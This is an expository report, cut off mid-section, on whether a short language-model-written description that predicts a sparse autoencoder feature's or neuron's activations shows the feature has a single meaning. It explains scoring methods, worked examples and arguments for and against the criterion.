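# Does a short description that predicts a neural feature's activations show that the feature has a single meaning?

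## Features, single meanings and how a description is scored

A unit inside a neural network is monosemantic if it responds to only one concept, and polysemantic if it responds to two or more unrelated concepts. The terms are used in mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research that studies how the internal parts of networks produce their outputs. Researchers can't read a unit's meaning directly from the network, but they can observe which inputs make it active. In the usual check, a language model receives examples of these inputs and proposes a short description, such as "legal terms". A language model then uses the description to predict where the unit will be active in new text. If the predictions are good, researchers often call the unit monosemantic.

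Researchers disagree about whether accurate guesses justify the label. Much of the disagreement depends on details of the procedure, so this report explains the procedure first.

### Neurons with several meanings

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token passes through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers for it. A neuron is one built-in position in that list, and its activation is the number at that position for a given token. The neuron fires when its activation is above zero or some other stated threshold. GPT-2 XL, the OpenAI model on which much of this work began, has 307,200 neurons, with 6,400 in each of its 48 layers (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023, *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*).

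Researchers hoped to find readable meanings in individual units before these models existed. Those who inspected earlier text networks by hand found neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets, negation or the length of a line, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recount in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field. But many neurons don't fit any such label. *Towards Monosemanticity*, by Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) at the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a web browser sends to a server) and Korean text. In a well-known example from an image network, one neuron responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Someone who knows only that such a neuron is active can't tell which of its triggers is present.

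One proposed cause of polysemantic neurons is superposition. A layer of 512 neurons can have at most 512 directions at right angles to one another, while text has far more than 512 properties worth tracking. Most of those properties are rare, and two given ones seldom occur together. Under the superposition hypothesis, a network can therefore represent each property as its own direction across many neurons, with overlapping directions that interfere a little on the few occasions when properties coincide. Each neuron then takes part in representing many properties and looks polysemantic when studied alone. Barez and colleagues still list superposition among the field's core hypotheses, and that classification seems right.

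Superposition is probably not the only reason neurons have several meanings. Bricken and colleagues describe a toy network with one on-or-off neuron and four kinds of input, A, B, C and D, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires on A alone, the network predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and guesses among three options otherwise, for an average loss (the penalty for giving low probability to the right token) of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires on both A and B, the network always guesses between two options, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training reduces loss, so it favors the neuron with two meanings, even though no directions overlap. Ordinary training does not push a language model toward units with one meaning each.

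### From a layer's activations to features

If the meaningful units are directions spread over many neurons, researchers have to find the directions. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few items from a large learned set. Write **x** for the layer's list of activations on one token. The SAE approximates it as

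$$\mathbf{x} \approx \hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Here each **d**ᵢ is a fixed direction of length one, **b** is a constant offset, and *f*ᵢ(**x**) is a number, zero or positive, for how much of that direction is present. The units *f*ᵢ are the SAE's features, and *f*ᵢ(**x**) is the feature's activation. The SAE computes it as

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b})+\mathbf{b}_e\big)_i$$

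where *W*ₑ and **b**ₑ are learned weights and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Training minimizes

$$\lVert \mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})$$

The squared term penalizes inaccurate reconstruction. The sum penalizes activity, which pushes most features to zero on any given token, and λ sets the relative weight of the two penalties. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) used an objective of this form in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, at about the same time as the Anthropic work.

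Bricken and colleagues applied the method to a layer of 512 neurons, using SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features, and focused on one with 4,096. One feature in that SAE fires on Arabic script. No neuron in the layer responds similarly. The neuron whose activations track the feature's most closely responds to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic is a small part.

The training objective rewards an SAE for reconstructing its input well from few active features, whether or not anyone can say what those features stand for. Researchers therefore have to check afterwards whether each feature has a single meaning, by examining what it does. Bricken and colleagues did some of this by eye. An SAE on a large model can have millions of features, so at that scale language models both describe the features and check the descriptions.

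### Predicting activations from a phrase

The automated procedure goes back to Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), who applied it to every neuron of GPT-2 XL in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. (Researchers use the word "feature" for any unit they propose as a carrier of meaning, so the same procedure serves for neurons and for SAE features.) It has two roles for a language model. The explainer writes the description, and the scorer, which many papers call the simulator, predicts activations from it. GPT-4 filled both roles. Lee and colleagues and Cunningham and colleagues, who reused the procedure, set out the steps:

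1. Run a large body of text through the network and record the unit's activation on every token. Bills and colleagues used 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens each, drawn from the model's own training data.
2. Take five excerpts with very high activations and give them to the explainer as a list of tokens, each with its activation beside it on a scale of 0 to 10. The explainer replies with a short description of what the unit fires on.
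3. Give the scorer the description and a different excerpt, with no activations shown. The scorer predicts an activation for each token.
4. Compute the correlation between predicted and real activations. This is the simulation score.

The correlation is Pearson's. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, writes it out for the pooled tokens of all the test excerpts. With *a* for the real activation of a token, *â* for the predicted one, and bars for averages over all tokens,

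$$r = \frac{\sum (a-\bar a)(\hat a-\bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum (a-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum (\hat a-\bar{\hat a})^2}}$$

A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the true activations, 0 means no linear relation, and a negative score means that the predictions tend to move in the opposite direction. Scale doesn't affect the score, so a scorer that predicts half the true value everywhere still gets a 1. Large activations count for much more than small ones, so a description that predicts the peaks can score well even if it misses much of the weak activity. If the scorer predicts the same number everywhere, the score is undefined, and Bricken and colleagues record it as 0.

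The score depends heavily on which test excerpts are chosen in step 3. Most units fire rarely, so ten random excerpts (640 tokens) will usually contain no strong activations to predict. The common compromise, top-and-random scoring, mixes five excerpts with very high activations and five random ones. Cunningham and colleagues concede that random text would be the better test if the sample were large enough.

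The first five features in one of their SAEs, which they list in arbitrary order, scored between −0.11 and 0.57. "Parts of individual names, especially last names" scored 0.33, "actions performed by a subject or object" −0.11, "instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" 0.55, and "legal terms and court case references" 0.19. The description that scored 0.57 mentions the number 5 first and then adds weaker activity on personal names and some nouns, which does not sound much like one meaning. GPT-2 XL's neurons did worse on the whole, with an average of 0.15, according to the original work as cited in *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024). Over 1,000 of them scored 0.8 or more. According to OpenAI's summary of *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, a score that high means that the description accounts for most of the neuron's *top-activating* behavior,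 which is a narrower claim than accounting for most of its behavior.

If the same model writes and scores a description, the description could in principle score well only because the model misunderstands it the same way in both roles. For this reason, *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) recommends using different models for the two roles. Bills and colleagues found that people also preferred the descriptions that scored well, as Atkinson and Feucht report in their course notes, *Automated Interpretability* (2024). *NeuronScope* (2026) still defines the quality of a description as the correlation between predicted and true activations on held-out data.

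### Detection and fuzzing

Simulation takes a lot of compute because the scorer has to produce a number for every token. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, proposed tests that need less and that score a description by how well it works as a yes-or-no classifier of whether the feature is active. SAE features are inactive on almost all tokens, so most of what there is to predict is whether a feature is on or off.

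In detection, the scorer receives the description and five whole texts in shuffled order, and answers 1 for each text that has the described property and 0 for each that does not. Paulo and colleagues used 100 texts that activate the feature, ten from each tenth of its activation range, and 100 that do not. Detection is more forgiving than simulation because the scorer does not have to locate the property within a text.

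In fuzzing, some tokens in each text are marked, and the scorer classifies the text by whether those tokens fit the description. Under the instructions reproduced in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), a text counts as correct only if every marked token fits. EleutherAI, the research group that introduced both tests in a 2024 post, made incorrect items by marking the wrong tokens in texts that activate the feature. In the version Chen describes, a random sampler instead marks tokens in texts that don't activate the feature, and the marks themselves can reveal the answer.

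Researchers usually report both tests as balanced accuracy:

$$\mathrm{BA} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\text{share of positive items answered yes} + \text{share of negative items answered no}\big)$$

For detection, the positive items are the texts that activate the feature; for fuzzing, they are the correctly marked ones. Balanced accuracy keeps unequal numbers of positive and negative items from inflating the score. EleutherAI used 50 activating and 20 non-activating texts in detection, so a scorer that always said yes would have been right 71% of the time, but its balanced accuracy would have been 0.5. SAEBench, a widely used set of tests for SAEs, instead reports the share of all texts that the scorer judges correctly, according to the formula in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025). Paulo and colleagues found a median of 0.51 on both tests when they paired features with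 random descriptions, and medians of about 0.76 for fuzzing and 0.74 for detection with the real ones.

Neither number separates the two ways in which a description can go wrong. Precision and recall do. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, treat a description as a flat claim: the unit fires on an input if and only if the input fits the description. Over a set of test inputs,

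$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{inputs that fit and fire}}{\text{inputs that fit}}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{inputs that fit and fire}}{\text{inputs that fire}}$$

EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that fires on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word 'stop'" is too broad. It has high recall because it covers every firing, but low precision because it also covers many places where the feature doesn't fire. The description "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow. It has high precision but low recall, because it misses the firings after "won't".

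Recall matters most for the question of single meaning, because a second meaning outside the description shows up as firings that the description does not cover. Bricken and colleagues call recall "specificity", and they took most care over it because they thought it mattered most for ruling out polysemanticity. Arabic script makes up 81% of the tokens on which their Arabic feature is active, although it is only 0.13% of the training text. Low recall does not prove a second meaning, because the description may be too narrow, as with "don't stop".

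Balanced accuracy can also be high when precision is very poor. If a feature fires on one text in ten thousand, about the rate Paulo and colleagues have in mind, it fires on 100 texts in a million. A scorer that accepts all 100 and wrongly accepts 1% of the rest, or 9,999 texts, has a balanced accuracy of 0.995 but a precision of about 1%.

### One invented feature, ten short texts

Suppose a feature fires on the words below. The explainer was shown only the first four kinds of text and describes the feature as "musical instruments". Each text has four words, each a single token. The scorer predicts an activation of 8 for every musical instrument and 0 for every other word.

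| Text | Real activation | Predicted activation | Detection answer | Marked word and fuzzing answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| she tuned her violin | violin 9 | violin 8 | yes | violin: yes |
| a flute played softly | flute 8 | flute 8 | yes | flute: yes |
| he sold his trumpet | trumpet 8 | trumpet 8 | yes | trumpet: yes |
| the clarinet came in | clarinet 7 | clarinet 8 | yes | clarinet: yes |
| the scalpel slipped twice | scalpel 6 | none | no (wrong) | scalpel: no (wrong) |
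| the piano needs tuning | none | piano 8 | yes (wrong) | needs: no |
| drums woke the street | none | drums 8 | yes (wrong) | street: no |
| rain fell all night | none | none | no | night: no |
| the vote was close | none | none | no | vote: no |
| prices rose in May | none | none | no | rose: no |

The simulation score is the Pearson correlation across the 40 pairs of numbers, *r* = 210.4 / √(257.9 × 326.4), or about 0.73.

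In detection, the scorer accepts four of the five activating texts and rejects three of the five silent ones, so the score is ½(0.8 + 0.6) = 0.70. In fuzzing, it accepts four of the five correctly marked texts and rejects all five incorrectly marked ones, so the score is ½(0.8 + 1) = 0.90. The fuzzing score is higher only because the random marks happened to miss "piano" and "drums". Six texts fit the description and the feature fires on four of them, so precision is 0.67. The feature fires on five texts and four of them fit the description, so recall is 0.80.

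If we change the description to "instruments held in the hand" without changing the feature, detection, fuzzing, precision and recall all become 1, and the simulation score, with 8 predicted for each of the five words, becomes 0.99. These scores evaluate the description directly and the feature only indirectly. They can't show whether violins and scalpels belong to one concept here or whether the new phrase is just worded to cover two.

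### The criterion and its four parts

The rule at issue, from here on "the criterion", is this: *if one short description accurately predicts a feature's activations on new inputs, the feature is monosemantic.* In symbols, for a feature *f*, a description *E*, a score *S* and a set of new inputs *Q*,

$$\text{there is an } E \text{ with } \mathrm{length}(E)\le L \text{ and } S(E,f;Q)\ge\tau \;\Rightarrow\; f \text{ is monosemantic}$$

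Many papers rely on the rule, though they seldom state it so directly. Cunningham and colleagues describe monosemantic features as those that appear to correspond to a single human-understandable explanation. *Beyond Redundancy* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compares several kinds of SAE by an automated score of this sort and concludes that its own design makes features more monosemantic because it scores higher.

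The implication runs only from prediction to single meaning, so under this criterion a feature that no short description predicts could still be monosemantic. But people who use the criterion as a test tend to read a low score as a sign of several meanings, which is a further claim that needs its own defense.

Hardly any studies fix *L*, the limit on a description's length. A limit is necessary because a long enough list of triggers would predict any feature, however jumbled. Paulo and colleagues instruct their explainer to be concise and not to list possible interpretations, but their scores don't account for length. One of their descriptions is 29 words long. It covers words for separation, such as buffers, zones and cushions, "or colloquialisms" such as "buff" and the television character Buffy, and it scored 0.95 on fuzzing and 0.93 on detection. The description joins different meanings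 with "or", and a word limit would not obviously prevent this, since a short phrase with a vague noun can also cover different meanings.

Whether a description "accurately predicts" a feature's activations depends on the type of score and the cut-off, so a description can meet one standard and fail another. Huang and colleagues used a simulation score of 0.8 as their cut-off for well-explained neurons in GPT-2 XL. Since 0.8 squared is 0.64, predictions at that cut-off leave 36% of the variance in the activations unexplained even after the best rescaling, and a rare second meaning accounts for much less than that. In Paulo and colleagues' tests, a feature for web addresses with query parameters scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation, because the scorer could recognize a correctly marked address but could not identify which parts of it the feature fires on. Across 800 descriptions, the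 rank correlation with simulation was 0.75 for fuzzing and 0.44 for detection.

A description's score depends on which inputs are used to test it. If we remove the scalpel, the piano and the drums from the ten texts above, "musical instruments" scores a perfect 1 on detection and more than 0.99 on simulation for the same feature. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, imagine a feature that fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up about 0.01% of tokens. A uniform random sample of text would probably contain neither, in which case it could not test any description of the feature. Bricken and colleagues ask for a description that stays accurate on diverse data, including artificial examples written to test it, which is a stricter requirement than accuracy on fresh excerpts from the same source.

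**From one phrase to one concept.** Even if the other three steps were settled, this one would still need an account of what one concept is, and there is no agreed account in the literature. *Learning from Emergence* (2023) notes the lack of a consensus definition and offers one relative to a fixed list of properties, under which a neuron is monosemantic if it is active only on inputs that share a specific property from the list. *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?* (2024) counts as a concept any interpretable property of the input that most people would recognize. By that standard, "instruments held in the hand" is probably a concept.

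In artificial settings, researchers can test directly whether a neuron has a single meaning, because they choose the list of properties it could respond to. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) trains tiny networks on known properties, switches on each property by itself, and divides a neuron's largest response by the sum of its responses to all of them. A neuron that responds to one property scores 1, and one that responds equally to two scores 0.5. The paper calls a neuron monosemantic if it scores above 0.999. This method doesn't use descriptions. Nobody has a complete list of properties for a real language model, so Zhang and Wang treat successful prediction as evidence of a single meaning. In their view, that evidence depends on how finely one divides concepts, on the test inputs, and on the models that write and apply the description.

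There are four competing views of this criterion. Its defenders think the test is sufficient, because to them a feature has a single meaning if a short phrase predicts its activations on new text. Some critics think it is too lenient, because a phrase can score well while leaving out a second meaning or combining two meanings into one. Others think it is too strict, because a feature may respond to exactly one thing that people have no short name for, a possibility OpenAI raised when it published the first scores. A fourth group thinks that records of when a feature fires are not enough to establish what it means. They also require an experiment that changes the feature's activation inside the network and shows that the output changes to match.

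## The case that a short predictive description is enough

A ten-word phrase is too short to list the tokens on which a feature fires. If it predicts thousands of activations in text that the explainer never saw, the feature must follow a fairly simple pattern that the phrase identifies. The criterion's defenders also count one such pattern as one meaning. This argument from compression strongly supports the claim about patterns and gives some weaker support to the claim about meaning.

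### The argument in bits

Suppose a feature fires on 100 of 10,000 tokens. A sender and a receiver both have the text, and the sender wants to tell the receiver which tokens fired. If the receiver knows only the overall rate, the message costs on average

$$10{,}000 \times H(0.01) \approx 808 \text{ bits}$$

where $H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$ is the average cost in bits of a yes-or-no answer when "yes" has probability *p*.

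Now give the receiver a description with a precision and a recall of 0.9. It fits 100 tokens, of which 90 fired, and it misses 10 firings among the other 9,900. The sender only has to correct the mistakes:

$$100 \times H(0.1) + 9{,}900 \times H(10/9{,}900) \approx 47 + 114 = 161 \text{ bits}$$

The message must also include the phrase. If all entries in GPT-2's vocabulary are treated as equally likely, each token takes log₂ 50,257, or about 15.6 bits, so a ten-token phrase takes 156 bits. This brings the total to 317 bits, about 60% less than the message would take without the description.

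A short description could hardly predict this well by luck. There are about 2⁸⁰³ ways to scatter 100 firings over 10,000 tokens. If every ten-token phrase, including gibberish, fits 100 of those tokens, then together the phrases match at most 2³¹² of the arrangements this closely, or fewer than one in 2⁴⁹⁰. Even an explainer that had seen the test text would almost never find a phrase that predicts this well for a feature with no pattern.

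A more realistic worry than random firing is that a feature has two patterns. Suppose the 100 firings split evenly between two unrelated concepts, and each concept has a ten-token phrase that is as accurate as before.

| Feature | Description | Phrase (bits) | Corrections (bits) | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | None | 0 | 808 | 808 |
| One concept | One phrase | 156 | 161 | 317 |
| Two concepts, 50 firings each | Phrase for one of them | 156 | 515 | 671 |
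| Two concepts, 50 firings each | Both phrases, joined by "or" | 328 | 161 | 489 |

Leaving a second concept of this size out of the description lowers recall to 0.45 and more than triples the corrections, while including it doubles the description's length. A test that requires accuracy and limits length would catch both cases. This is probably the best reason to think that the criterion depends on the number of meanings and not merely on whether there is a pattern.

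This reasoning has limits, some of which are visible in the same numbers. The number of extra bits needed when a description leaves out a concept depends on that concept's share of the firings, so leaving out a rare second meaning adds very few. Longer text also makes it easier to justify adding an "or" to the description. With a million tokens and 10,000 firings, the number of bits saved grows a hundredfold while a phrase takes the same number of bits to write, so a description of about 4,000 tokens would still save more bits than it uses. Counting bits therefore can't supply the missing limit on length, and somebody has to choose it.

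The price of 15.6 bits per token also hides an assumption about the receiver. "Arabic script" is a cheap message only to someone who already has the concept. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, give the general form of the calculation:

$$\text{total length} = L(\text{explanation}) + L(\text{behavior} \mid \text{explanation})$$

The last term measures how much correction the explanation needs to match what the network does. They propose setting a minimum accuracy and then finding the simplest explanation that reaches it. This closely resembles the criterion, with its threshold τ and limit *L*. But they concede that an explanation's complexity is subjective and depends on the interpreter's goals, prior knowledge and abilities.

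A defender of the criterion can accept this and argue that whether a feature has a single meaning always depends on who is interpreting it, and that the people who will use the label speak the language of the description. This position is coherent, but under it "monosemantic" describes the fit between a feature and a language rather than a fact about the network alone.

### Does compression find meaningful units?

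Some researchers have used the same principle to explain why SAEs find meaningful features in the first place. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat an SAE as a code. The sender transmits which features are active and how strongly, and the receiver uses the feature directions to rebuild the layer's activations. If *L*₀ features out of *D* are active and each activation takes *B* bits, one token costs at most about

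$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D) \text{ bits}$$

For a public SAE on GPT-2, with 65 active features out of 25,000 and 7 bits each, this comes to 1,405 bits. Sending the layer's 768 raw activations takes 5,376 bits. At the opposite extreme, an SAE could give every possible 128-token input its own feature, so that only one feature is ever active. By the same formula, that takes about 2,006 bits. (The paper prints 13,993, which is 7 × 1,999, but the formula gives 7 + 1,999.) The ordinary SAE needs the fewest bits with either figure, although the comparison slightly favors it because its reconstruction loses some information and the others lose none.

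Ayonrinde and colleagues then trained SAEs of different widths on images of handwritten digits, all with the same reconstruction error. The widest SAEs had features that looked like whole digits from the training set, while the narrowest had small fragments. An SAE of intermediate width gave the shortest code, and its features looked like pen strokes that many digits share. Most people asked to name the parts of a handwritten digit would probably choose strokes too. In this case, the features that gave the shortest code were also the most meaningful, as the compression argument would predict.

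The result doesn't carry over directly to verbal descriptions, because this account counts only the bits needed to encode activations. Ayonrinde and colleagues note that putting a feature into natural language would take an additional step, in which someone interprets when the feature fires or what happens when they intervene on it. They also argue that short codes aren't enough for interpretability. People must also be able to understand each feature without checking which others are active, a property they call independent additivity. The criterion assumes this property, because it tests one description against one feature at a time.

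Evidence from language models is less encouraging than the results on digits. A year earlier, Bricken and colleagues had looked for a similar measure, hoping that the best SAE would be the one that minimized the total information in the SAE and the data. This measure generally didn't match how interpretable the features seemed to them. SAEs with hundreds of active features per token could score better than much sparser ones because they reconstructed the activations more accurately.

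Compression may not favor single features as the units of meaning. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) compares codes for the activations of DINOv3, an image model, at equal accuracy. The shortest code groups directions into blocks of two to four, while an SAE that gives each feature its own direction produces a longer code. If we use description length to decide what counts as one meaningful unit, then some units need several numbers, and a description that predicts one of those numbers would cover only part of a unit.

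### A test that can fail

The simpler, practical argument for the criterion is that researchers need some way to sort thousands or millions of units, and this test takes little effort, anyone can repeat it, and bad descriptions score poorly. Its advantages are clearest when it is compared with earlier methods.

Researchers used to look at a neuron's strongest firings and decide whether they had something in common. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) used this method to test a change to a model's activation function. The change made strongly active neurons suppress weaker ones, which they hoped would encourage the model to represent each concept with one neuron. Some of the team rated neurons from models with and without the change, without knowing which model each neuron came from.

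For each neuron, the rater saw about 20 snippets of text, each a few paragraphs long, with the firing tokens shaded by strength. After one or two minutes, the rater marked the neuron as interpretable if a single rule or category explained at least 80% of the strongest firings. The instructions gave the word "apple" and any phrase relating to music as examples of such rules or categories. The raters covered 600 neurons, 60 from each version of the model at each of five sizes, plus 60 from a control model.

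In models of 1 to 40 layers, about 35% of neurons were interpretable without the change and about 60% with it. In the 64-layer model, the shares were 33% and 42%, or 20 neurons and 25, a difference that chance could easily produce. Elhage and colleagues suggest that neurons in larger models may represent more sophisticated concepts, which a rater is less likely to identify in two minutes.

The earlier 80% rule resembles the criterion because it also requires one short description that accounts for most of what a unit does. But the raters formed the description and checked it on the same snippets, so they didn't have to predict anything. They saw only snippets where the neuron fired strongly, so they saw text that fit the description without activating the neuron only if it happened to appear in one of those snippets. They therefore estimated recall at the top of the activation range and had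 almost no information about precision.

The raters' standards differed too. One accepted about 20% of the ordinary neurons while the other two accepted about 40%, apparently because the first was less willing to ignore small activations. Elhage and colleagues later added a note to the paper that they had grown "more pessimistic about this metric", because a neuron with one meaning when it fires strongly may well have others when it fires weakly.

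Automated scoring fixes several of these problems because it tests a written description on new text, including some that does not activate the unit. Anyone who doubts the result can write another example and test it. Automated scoring also saves a lot of labor. At one to two minutes per neuron, a human rater would need about 5,000 to 10,000 hours to rate the 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL.

Bricken and colleagues used both human and automated ratings to compare SAE features with neurons from the same layer. For the human rating, they divided each unit's activation range into 11 intervals, so that weak firings counted as well as strong ones. One author, again blind to which units were neurons, rated 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons on a 14-point scale. The scale gave up to 3 points for confidence in the interpretation, 5 for how well the firings matched it, 3 for how well the unit's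 effects on the output matched it, and 3 for how specific it was. The median feature interval scored 12, while the median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it.

For the automated rating, Anthropic's Claude 2 wrote a description of each feature from 49 examples, then predicted the feature's activations in 60 new snippets of nine tokens each, or 540 predictions per feature. Thirty snippets came from across the feature's activation range, ten were random, and twenty contained the tokens that most activate the feature, but in different contexts. Those twenty make the test much harder to pass with a description that only names a token. If a feature fires on "the" only in writing about machine learning, the description "the word 'the'" will wrongly predict firings on "the" in other kinds of writing. Features again scored far better than neurons.

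In a further test, Claude used the same descriptions to judge which of 100 tokens each feature makes more likely as the next word. It averaged 74% correct for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. This is some evidence that the descriptions captured more than when a feature fires, although the model that wrote them had already seen the ten tokens that each feature promotes most.

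The main empirical support for relying on the automated score is its agreement with a careful human rater. The two don't always agree. In a control with shuffled weights, features had a higher median automated score than those of the trained network, but not higher human ratings.

For a few features, Bricken and colleagues replaced the phrase with a program that estimates how much more likely a piece of text is under the description than in general, then compared its estimates with the feature's activations. They acknowledge choosing features for which this was easy. The correlation was 0.80 for a feature that fires on DNA sequences, 0.74 for Arabic script, 0.55 for Hebrew, and 0.38 for base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. They still consider the base64 feature quite specific and mostly blame the program, which also gives high scores to strings of hexadecimal digits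 that a different feature handles. So even with a fully explicit description, they investigated the low correlation rather than concluding from it that the feature was not specific.

### Who relies on the criterion

Bricken and colleagues did not regard a predictive description as enough. They wrote that a set of features is useful for interpreting a network under three conditions:

1. People can describe which inputs activate each feature, and the description holds on diverse and artificial data.
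2. People can interpret what happens in later layers when a feature's activation changes, and this is consistent with the description of its inputs.
3. The features account for a significant part of what the layer does.

The criterion covers only the description of inputs. Bricken and colleagues checked effects separately by switching the Arabic feature off, which made Arabic text harder for the model to predict, and by holding features at high values, which produced text that matched the descriptions. Their SAE preserved 79% of the layer's contribution to prediction. They still did not believe their features were completely monosemantic, because the low activations might carry other meanings. They wrote that "we do not have any metric we trust more than human judgment".

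Later work has often kept the score and dropped the other requirements. Xu and colleagues come closest to stating the criterion outright. In their appendix, they introduce the automated score as a way to quantify monosemanticity objectively, and explain that a high score means the feature "represents a single, coherent concept, which is the definition of high monosemanticity". In a case study of the word "apples", they labeled each feature by what its five most activating tokens had in common, such as "plural nouns", "fruits" or "Apple/ios", and called it polysemantic if they could find no common concept. Five tokens are very little evidence that a feature has one meaning or several.

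Other papers make a weaker claim with the same score. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* uses the automated score to measure interpretability, which leaves open whether an interpretable feature has one meaning. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) breaks a small language model's weights into about 10,000 simple parts and uses their labels as working evidence, concluding from them that one attention layer mostly attends to the previous token. It also notes that one part of that layer sometimes fires outside mathematical notation, which slightly contradicts its label. Its argument does not rest on the labels alone, because it also switches parts off to see how the model's predictions change.

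Zhang and Wang criticize the usual scores but replace them with another test of prediction. They give a judge model a feature's description and three inputs, one each from the low, middle and high parts of the feature's activation range, and have it rank the inputs by activation. Random guessing would be right one time in six. Across more than 600 SAEs, the judge was right 61.8% of the time for the quarter of features that contribute most to total activation and 64.1% of the time for the rest. Zhang and Wang interpret the gap as a sign that the features that contribute most are less monosemantic.

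Most users of predictive scores can't check them against known concepts. Synthetic data makes this check possible, and in 210 SAEs trained on such data, the features that contribute most were again less likely to fire on only one concept. This supports using predictive scores to compare large groups of features, but it is much weaker evidence that any particular feature with a good score has one meaning.

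Some researchers measure whether a feature has a single meaning without using descriptions. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) lists several such measures, including one based on how much a concept classifier's performance changes when features are added or removed, and proposes another that needs neither concept labels nor a separate model to judge similarity. These measures avoid the problems of wording and length. They also lose an advantage of the criterion, because a score alone doesn't specify what the feature means, so nobody can refute it by writing a new sentence.

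That advantage supports a weaker rule than strict sufficiency. If a feature's description has passed a hard test, we can treat the feature as having a single meaning until someone finds a text where the description fails. Most papers that use the score need only this weaker rule. But the rule is only as reliable as the search for such texts, and sampling ordinary text is a weak way to find them.

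## The case that it is too lenient: descriptions that hide a second meaning

A feature with two unrelated meanings can pass the usual tests in at least three ways. Its description may leave out the rarer meaning, list both meanings, or use a phrase vague enough to cover both. Critics who find the criterion too lenient argue that a high score doesn't rule out any of these, and they are right about the scores in common use. But they also assume that we can tell one concept from two, which is hard without an agreed list of concepts.

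### When the description leaves out the rarer meaning

Suppose a feature fires on a fraction *p* of tokens, always with the same strength. We can set that strength to 1, because scale doesn't affect a correlation. A share *s* of the firings fit the description. The scorer predicts 1 on those tokens and 0 on all others, so it produces no false positives.

The real activations average *p*, the predicted ones average *sp*, and both are 1 on a fraction *sp* of tokens. The covariance is therefore *sp* − *p* · *sp* = *sp*(1 − *p*), and the variances are *p*(1 − *p*) and *sp*(1 − *sp*). The simulation score is

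$$r = \frac{sp(1-p)}{\sqrt{p(1-p)\cdot sp(1-sp)}} = \sqrt{s}\,\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{1-sp}} \approx \sqrt{s}$$

The approximation holds when the feature fires rarely, because the second root is then close to 1. The square root of a share is closer to 1 than the share itself, so the score is always higher than the share of firings that the description covers.

| Share of firings that fit the description | Simulation score | Detection score | Chance that five random firings all fit |
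|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 77% |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 59% |
| 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 33% |
| 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 11% |
| 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 3% |

The detection scores assume a perfect scorer, which accepts every text that fits the description and rejects all others. Its balanced accuracy is ½(*s* + 1).

A neuron can reach Huang and colleagues' cut-off of 0.8 even if 36% of its firings are unrelated to its description. The median detection score that Paulo and colleagues found, about 0.74, is roughly what a perfect scorer would get from a description that misses half of the firings. Real scorers also make mistakes, so we can't conclude that the typical description misses half, but the score doesn't rule that out.

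A second meaning lowers the simulation score even less if the feature fires more weakly on it, because the correlation weights each firing by the square of its strength. If the feature fired half as strongly on the second meaning as on the main one, the second meaning could account for half of all firings and the score would still be 0.89.

The last column of the table concerns the explainer, which often sees only five excerpts. If these are independent draws from the feature's firings, a meaning that accounts for 10% of the firings is absent from all five 59% of the time. It is absent from both these five and five further test excerpts 35% of the time, and then it doesn't lower the score. Bricken and colleagues gave their explainer a larger sample of 49 examples, which would almost certainly include a 10% meaning but would miss a 1% meaning 61% of the time.

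SAEs are meant to separate meanings, but they may not make this problem rare. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) proves, in a mathematical model where the true concepts are known, that a stricter limit on polysemanticity makes an SAE either less sparse or less accurate. How polysemantic the best SAE is depends on how often concepts occur together. A detection test can also easily miss a second meaning that often occurs with the first. If a feature fires on both violins and conductors, the description "violins" will correctly pick out many of the texts in which only the word "conductor" activated it.

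### Lists and vague phrases

An explainer that does notice both meanings can name both. Research showed how this affects accuracy before language models wrote any descriptions. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) studied 512 neurons in a late layer of a network that recognizes scenes in photographs. They used a search program to combine 1,105 labels for scenes, objects, parts and colors into formulas with AND, OR and NOT. They scored each formula by intersection over union, the number of pixels where the neuron fires and the formula holds, divided by the number where at least one is true.

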